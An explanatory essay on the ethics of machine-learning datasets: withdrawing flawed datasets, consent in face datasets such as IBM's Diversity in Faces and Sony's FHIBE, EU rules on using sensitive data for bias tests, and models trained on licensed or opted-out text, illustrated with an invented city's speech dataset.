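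A maker may have to choose between cleaning a dataset and retiring it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends updating a benchmark when the faulty part, such as wrong labels or copyrighted items, can be separated from the rest. It also proposes letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations declare a benchmark retired, since its makers may have moved on to other work or may not want to admit its problems.

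For the fifth step, *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021) proposes a standard report in which the dataset's maker describes the risks, the measures to limit the damage, the timetable, a way to appeal, what happens to the data afterwards, and how publishers should check for continued use. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests attaching this report to the dataset's permanent identifier, together with the original description. It reproduces a warning from the website Papers with Code that the Tiny Images dataset had been retracted and should not be used. Meta closed Papers with Code in 2025, so records of withdrawals also need to be stored somewhere that will last.

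### Why withdrawn datasets stay in use

Tiny Images held 80 million pictures, each only 32 pixels square, sorted under more than 50,000 nouns from WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, showed that the nouns included offensive terms and that nobody had asked the people in the pictures for their consent. The makers withdrew the dataset that year and asked everyone to delete their copies. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), they didn't try to clean it because they thought it was too large to check and the pictures were too small for people to recognise what was in them.

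CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two smaller datasets taken from Tiny Images, are still standard tests for image classifiers. Their makers had people check the pictures and used ordinary categories such as "frog" and "truck", so the offensive labels didn't carry over. The objection about consent still applies, at least to CIFAR-100, which has categories for babies, boys, girls, men and women. A notice about Tiny Images gives CIFAR-100 users no guidance on this problem.

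Microsoft built MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of roughly ten million photographs of 100,000 people, to train and test face recognition. It took the dataset down in April 2019, within days of a second critical report, and later told a journalist that it had done so "because the research challenge is over". The website then showed only filler text and no longer included the licence, so new users could not read the rule against passing on copies.

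In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied what happened after datasets were withdrawn. They read 946 papers that cited at least one of three datasets: MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, which had both been withdrawn, and a face dataset that is still available. DukeMTMC consisted of video of people on Duke University's campus, and one of its makers apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with people.

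| After withdrawal in 2019 | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on two file-sharing sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with the original images | 5 available | 2 available |
| Collections of trained models | 20 available | None found |
| Uses in 2020 in a 20% sample of papers | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was typical, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives about 270 times in 2020 and DukeMTMC or its derivatives about 365 times, even though DukeMTMC's original files seem to be gone. Most DukeMTMC users worked with a derived version cropped for a related task, so the loss of the original hardly affected them.

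The derived versions also lost their restrictions. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but of 21 collections of models trained on it, only three kept that limit. Anyone could download a model from the other 18 and build a product without handling a photograph. Peng and colleagues also blame the two teams that made the datasets for not clearly telling researchers to stop using the data. An author or reviewer who noticed the missing website might have assumed that somebody had forgotten to renew it.

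Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used it in December 2022. But the two counts used different searches, and neither covers private use by companies.

Some critics of these datasets doubt that withdrawal is the right response. Birhane and her co-authors write that it is often "a step backwards" because it does little about the underlying problems. Crawford and Paglen worry that when a dataset disappears, nobody can study the assumptions built into systems that learned from it. Auditors can examine only the datasets that makers release, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own work may encourage companies to disclose even less. These are good reasons to let approved researchers study a retired dataset under supervision when its contents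 are lawful, but they don't justify keeping illegal images or somebody's passport online.

### What the maker still owes, and who pays

After releasing a dataset, its maker still owes users and data subjects a working address, corrections, warnings and an honest account if the dataset is withdrawn. Peng and colleagues think others should share this work, with conference committees asking authors about the data they used and users checking whether a dataset is still in good standing. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) argues that users themselves benefit from planning for a dataset's withdrawal, because it makes their results more reliable and may protect them from liability.

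The organisation that hosts the files is probably in the best position to do the routine work, because it knows who downloaded them and often outlasts the project that made them. In Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan applies this to a planned American computing service for researchers. He suggests that the service pass messages between dataset makers and users, provide a way to report ethical violations, and scrutinise more closely anyone who wants to release a derived dataset or a trained model, since this amounts to republishing the data.

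Upkeep is hard to fund because research grants usually pay for making a dataset and end soon afterwards. LAION, which describes itself as a non-profit with limited resources, needed eight months and the unpaid help of several other organisations to clean a list that companies had used for free. A funder could require a budget for upkeep before paying for collection, and a maker could charge commercial users a fee, as the Esethu licence does. If nobody will pay for upkeep, the maker should set a deletion date before releasing the dataset.

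### The invented city and a caller who withdraws

The city keeps its recordings on its own servers, so it has no strangers to notify. It has already told callers that after 1 June it can't remove what the software learned from their calls, because a trained model can't easily forget. That left open how long a caller would have to put up with the old version, so the city adds a rule:

> If you withdraw after 1 June, we will delete your recording and its transcript, including backup copies, within 30 days, and tell you when we have finished. We will keep using our current software, which was trained on your call, until 1 June next year. On that day we will delete it and replace it with a version trained without your recording.

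The city can make this promise because its recogniser is small enough to retrain every year. The yearly cost comes out of the help line's running budget, since the project's own money will be gone by then. If the software puts one caller's private details into another caller's transcript, the city will switch it off and retrain it at once.

One caller's six minutes make no measurable difference to accuracy. Even if every D speaker who released a call withdrew it, the city would still have the association's 120 hours, and by its simple rule the error in D would rise only from 13.2% to 14.1%, within the 15% that the city promised. But the city would also lose the ten hours of real calls it keeps for testing, and would know only how well the software transcribes people who are acting. The city decides that if this happens, people will transcribe the calls in D until enough new callers release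 calls for a proper test.

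## Choosing when the standards conflict

The invented city gave up about 140 hours of calls in language D because it refused to treat silence as consent. IBM faced a similar choice in 2019 with photographs of faces, and used them without getting consent from the people pictured.

### Diversity in Faces

In 2018, *Gender Shades* found high error rates for darker-skinned women in three companies' programs, including IBM's. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) blamed such errors on narrow training data. In six of the eight well-known face datasets they compared, more than 80% of the faces were lighter-skinned. They wanted data with enough coverage and balance, and thought that measuring age, sex and skin colour was not enough to judge this.

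IBM started with 100 million photographs from Flickr and kept those that still carried a Creative Commons licence. Software found the faces and discarded any that were blurred, tiny or turned away, which left about 970,000. IBM published ten sets of measurements for these faces, including the distances between features, symmetry, skin colour, and a program's guess at age and gender.

Nobody had asked the people pictured in IBM's face dataset for permission. In 2020, two Illinois residents sued IBM under a state law that requires companies to get written permission before collecting measurements of someone's face. They also sued Amazon and Microsoft, which had obtained the dataset. A federal judge ruled for those two companies in 2022 because too little of what they did had happened in Illinois.

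The lawsuits were therefore about the same measurements that IBM offered for the sake of fairness. The gain in coverage was also smaller than the dataset's name suggests. Merler and colleagues chose pictures only by colour, size, quality and pose. They expected the result to follow the mix of people on Flickr, which they knew was skewed, and they acknowledge that the dataset isn't fully balanced. The need for representative data is a poor excuse for skipping consent if the data turn out not to be representative, although IBM could answer that it was offering a way to study diversity and that balance would come later.

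### FHIBE

Sony AI, Sony's research arm, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. According to its *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025), it is the first public, demographically balanced dataset of its kind with proper consent, licensing and pay. Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that participants received detailed information about the project and its risks, and PhoneWorld's *Sony AI Launches FHIBE* adds that they can ask for removal at any time. Sony can honor these requests more easily in its own copy than in copies others have downloaded.

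| | Diversity in Faces | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 970,000 faces | 10,318 images of 1,981 people |
| Source | Flickr photographs | Paid participants from 81 countries or regions |
| Consent of the people shown | None | Informed consent |
| Purpose | Studying how faces differ, to improve face recognition | Testing image software for bias |
| Main limit | Follows the mix of people on Flickr | Few people from each country |

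The work took three years, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025). AllMind, a news aggregator, reports that the initial collection cost more than $750,000, or about $73 an image and $380 a person. At the same rate per image, IBM's 970,000 faces would have cost about $70 million, though the price per image would probably fall if each person posed for more pictures.

FHIBE averages only about 24 people per country. A program that made no mistakes on 24 people from one country could still have a true error rate as high as 12% there. People who agree to be photographed for money may also differ from those who don't, much as the D speakers who released their calls may differ from the rest.

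Still, FHIBE is for testing, and a test set can be small. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only 1,270 portraits to find a gap of more than 30 points. At that scale, a company with a moderate budget can get both consent and coverage. The conflict is much sharper for training data, where developers want millions of pictures and would have to pay for them.

### Sensitive data for bias tests in the EU

Testing software on each group requires knowing who belongs to it. In the EU, the GDPR forbids organisations to use "special categories" of information, such as ethnic origin, health or religion, unless an exception applies. The AI Act originally made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems who were looking for bias.

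European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, moved that exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of all other AI. They may process sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and only if they meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
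- The organisation limits reuse and protects the data with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why nothing else would do.

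Consent isn't on the list, and the regulation's preamble calls bias detection a substantial public interest, which is a separate ground from consent under the GDPR. Its example is risk scores for public permits, which can shut some groups out of services. EDF (2026), a European disability organisation, also points out that biased AI can harm disabled people. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January for the exception to stay strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary".

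For systems that aren't high-risk, Article 4a permits tests for bias but doesn't require them, so a company can avoid finding out whether its software is biased. Developers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act can already run such tests, but their duty under Article 10 to look for bias doesn't start until December 2027.

Article 4a would not have helped IBM publish Diversity in Faces, because it forbids sharing the data and requires deletion. Anyone who wants to publish a lasting test set that records people's ethnic origin probably has to ask their permission, as Sony did. The article is better suited to private checks. The invented city could use it to process health data when testing whether its recogniser fails callers whose speech has been affected by a stroke. The city would first have to show that acted calls wouldn't reveal the problem, and would have to delete the medical notes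 afterwards.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

Developers of language models can't ask every writer on the web for permission, but they can limit training to text whose owners have already licensed it for any use. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, British parliamentary debates, old books and computer code. They excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

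They also had to guard against "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. Because a Creative Commons mark on a web page may cover only one picture, they checked the 1,000 largest websites in their web collection by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The 1-trillion model beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did well on academic knowledge and especially on code, but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. The researchers cite evidence that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. The licence requirement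 thus favours people who write at work or for institutions and excludes much of what others write for pleasure.

Open licences are also weaker than full consent. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose one may never have thought about AI training, though most such licences permit use in formats not yet invented.

Kandpal and colleagues compared Comma with older models that differed from it in several ways besides the data. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) removed most of those differences by training the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from each dataset.

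| Training data | Origin | Average score on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages, mostly without a licence | 0.57 |
| MixtureVitae | Permissively licensed text, and much text generated by models | 0.56 |
| Comma's training data | Public domain and openly licensed text | 0.50 |
| Common Corpus, English part | Public domain and openly licensed text | 0.47 |

*MixtureVitae* (2025) concludes from its own tests that capable models don't need indiscriminately scraped copyrighted text. The table supports this less than it seems to, because MixtureVitae's near-tie with FineWeb-Edu comes almost entirely from two tests that favor models trained on questions and instructions. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu scores 0.64 to MixtureVitae's 0.59, and two other web datasets did better than FineWeb-Edu overall. Much of MixtureVitae's advantage over the other licensed datasets probably comes from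 its model-generated text. Kandpal and colleagues deliberately left such text out of their dataset because they thought it unclear whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

Openly licensed text may also run short. To train Comma on 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

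For a narrow task, the loss in accuracy from using only permissively licensed data can be small. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned (trained further for one task) on 2,657 articles with one fine-tuned on only the 1,431 that were permissively licensed. The second was 1.2 percentage points less accurate, and some of that loss would come from using fewer articles, whatever their license.

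### Models that respect opt-outs

A less strict approach is to train on web text but leave out sites that block AI crawlers. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) dropped from FineWeb-Edu every site whose robots.txt file blocked an AI crawler in January 2025, including pages collected years earlier. The filter removed 8% of the tokens. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The models averaged 42.5 and 42.8 respectively on ten tests of general knowledge, a difference too small to matter. When they also excluded 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6.

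The loss was small partly because refusing did not work very well. The *New York Times*'s refusal reduced the share of documents containing 50 consecutive words from its site by only about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

The model trained without the sites that refused crawling was, however, worse at facts from tables and lists and at resisting false claims designed to mislead it, and leaving out medical publishers reduced medical knowledge. Lawenda cites a count in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Respecting refusals may therefore shift the remaining news towards less reliable sources, although Fan and colleagues found no general harm from this yet.

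The Swiss Apertus project applies the same policy at a much larger scale. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report removing old copies of pages from sites whose owners have since opted out. For MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with pictures, they considered keeping only sites whose robots.txt rules they had on record. This would have discarded about 96% of the collection, so they removed only the sites known to refuse, which made up about 2% of it. Nearly everything they kept came from sites whose wishes they didn't know.

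They report these average scores for models before the final training that turns them into assistants:

| Model | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, mathematics and code | Tests in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 43.5 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, with published training data | 42.6 | 54.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with unpublished data | 42.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with unpublished data | 60.1 | 71.9 | 48.3 |

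Apertus performs about as well as Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and better on reasoning. It is nearly 17 points behind Qwen3.5 on knowledge. The larger Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, scored 47.3 on knowledge, while a Qwen3.5 model less than half its size scored 67.7. These models differ in budget and method as well as data, so the table doesn't show how much respecting permission lowers scores. Fan and colleagues found that removing sites that had opted out made almost no difference to performance, so opt-outs are unlikely to explain most of a 17-point gap. Part of it could come from licensed, commissioned or generated material that richer developers can afford.

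In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an engineer whose company works with Apertus estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. A Zurich agency hasn't used Apertus for clients because its answers don't stick closely enough to the sources. But the canton of Ticino is moving its translation of administrative documents to Apertus, which is good at the Swiss national languages. For a migration office with confidential papers, a weaker model whose training data is known can be the better choice.

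### One language dataset, open or on terms

Permission to train is only part of the question for small languages, whose speakers may want a say in later uses too. Rajab and colleagues could have given their isiXhosa recordings to everyone free of charge, instead of charging companies from outside Africa. The choice affects each party differently:

| Party | If everyone may use the recordings | On the makers' terms |
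|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa speakers | Any company can build for them at once | Fewer companies may build, but fees pay for more recordings |
| Large foreign company | Free training data | Pays, or leaves the language out |
| African start-up | Free data, and the same data for its biggest rivals | Free data, while foreign rivals pay |
| Non-commercial researcher | Free | Free |

Whether charging a fee is better for the speakers depends on how the foreign company responds. If it pays, nearly everyone else is better off. If it drops isiXhosa from its product, the speakers lose a service and the dataset's makers earn nothing. No fee income has been reported, which is a reason to doubt that companies will pay, though the licence is new.

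Starting with licence terms seems sensible when nobody knows what companies will do, because the makers can drop the terms later but can't recall copies after an open release. However, a speaker who needs voice software now gains little from a better deal in five years. The makers could also publish an hour or two of recordings as a free test set and keep the rest under licence. Any company could then see how badly its recogniser handles isiXhosa, which might persuade some of them to pay.

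### Four rules for deciding

Makers can settle such conflicts by giving one standard a veto, setting minimums, adding up scores or letting the people affected decide.

A veto rejects any dataset that fails the chosen standard, however good it is otherwise. Cifor and colleagues come close to this on consent. A veto is easy to explain and hard to bargain away, and a consent veto would have stopped Diversity in Faces. But a veto treats a slight failure like a total one, so a single unwilling person in the background of a photograph could block a dataset of a million pictures. Each added veto can also block more projects. If each of four standards could block a project, and a project had a 70% chance of passing each one independently, only 24% of projects would pass. Finally, using a veto means assuming that doing nothing is harmless, which isn't true for people whom existing software already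 fails.

Minimum thresholds require an acceptable level on every standard and allow trade-offs above it. They handle small failures better, because a maker can accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for better consent. But someone has to choose the minimums, and a team will be tempted to choose ones it already meets. A small change in a minimum can also reverse the decision about a dataset. Standards that are easy to count, such as error rates, tend to get precise minimums, while the requirement for community benefit is left vague.

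Weighted scores always produce an answer, but the weights can decide it. Suppose two invented datasets receive these marks out of ten:

| Dataset | Consent | Representativeness | Benefit | Accountability | Average | Average with consent counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Volunteered | 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

With equal weights, the scraped dataset gets the best score, although nobody agreed to be in it. Counting consent twice reverses the result. Neither choice of weights justifies letting good coverage make up for taking people's data, and a reader who sees only the final score won't know that this happened.

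Letting the people affected decide gives the choice to those who will bear the consequences, but it doesn't settle who counts as affected. If the invented city's callers voted in proportion to their hours, speakers of A would have 70% of the votes and speakers of D 2%. Future callers would have no vote, nor would the neighbours and relatives whom callers mention. People also need time and clear information to decide well, and whoever drafts the question can steer the answer.

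Vetoes seem best for harms that nobody can undo, such as releasing private details, and minimums for qualities that vary by degree, such as accuracy. The people affected are well placed to set the minimums, as the D speakers' council did when it required the city to get no more than 15% of words wrong. Scores are safest for ranking options that have already passed the vetoes and met the minimums.

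### The invented city gets a request

A neighbouring city that also has speakers of C and D asks for a copy of the invented city's dataset. Callers agreed only to their own city's use, so the invented city writes to them again. Suppose callers with 610 hours of recordings agree to share them, and the D speakers' council agrees in writing to share the 120 acted hours too. Ten hours of real calls in each language are for testing. The last column uses the invented city's simple rule, 5 + 100/√hours.

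| Language | Hours to share | Hours for training | Expected share of words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 300 | 10.8% |
| B | 170 | 160 | 12.9% |
| C | 110 | 100 | 15.0% |
| D | 140, of which 120 acted | 130 | 13.8% |

An auditor listens to 1,000 of the 6,100 real calls, chosen at random. In four of them, the transcribers missed a detail that identifies somebody other than the caller, such as a neighbour with debts. At that rate, the whole release would contain about 24 such calls.

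The city tries two rules. The first, a consent veto, bars it from sharing any recording that identifies someone who hasn't agreed. The second requires that at most 1% of calls identify such a person, that the expected error be no more than 15% in every language offered, and that each language have at least ten hours of real calls for testing. The city also considers sharing only the acted recordings.

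| Proposal | Consent veto | Minimum thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| All 730 hours | Refuse, because of about 24 calls | Release, since 0.4% of calls is under the limit and every language passes |
| The 120 acted hours of D | Release, since everyone agreed and the calls are invented | Refuse, because there are no real calls for testing |

The rules give conflicting answers on each proposal. The minimums are also sensitive to small changes, because C only just passes. If one C caller withdrew a six-minute call, the expected error would rise to about 15.005% and the city would have to refuse.

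The city follows the veto because it can't get a recording back once another city has it. It sends the acted recordings, with a warning that nobody has tested them alone on real calls. The neighbouring city can check a recogniser on calls from its own residents who agree. The first city then pays someone to listen to the other 5,100 real calls, which takes 510 hours, or about 13 working weeks. Once the transcribers have removed the details the listener finds, both rules should allow the full release, provided no C caller has withdrawn in the meantime.
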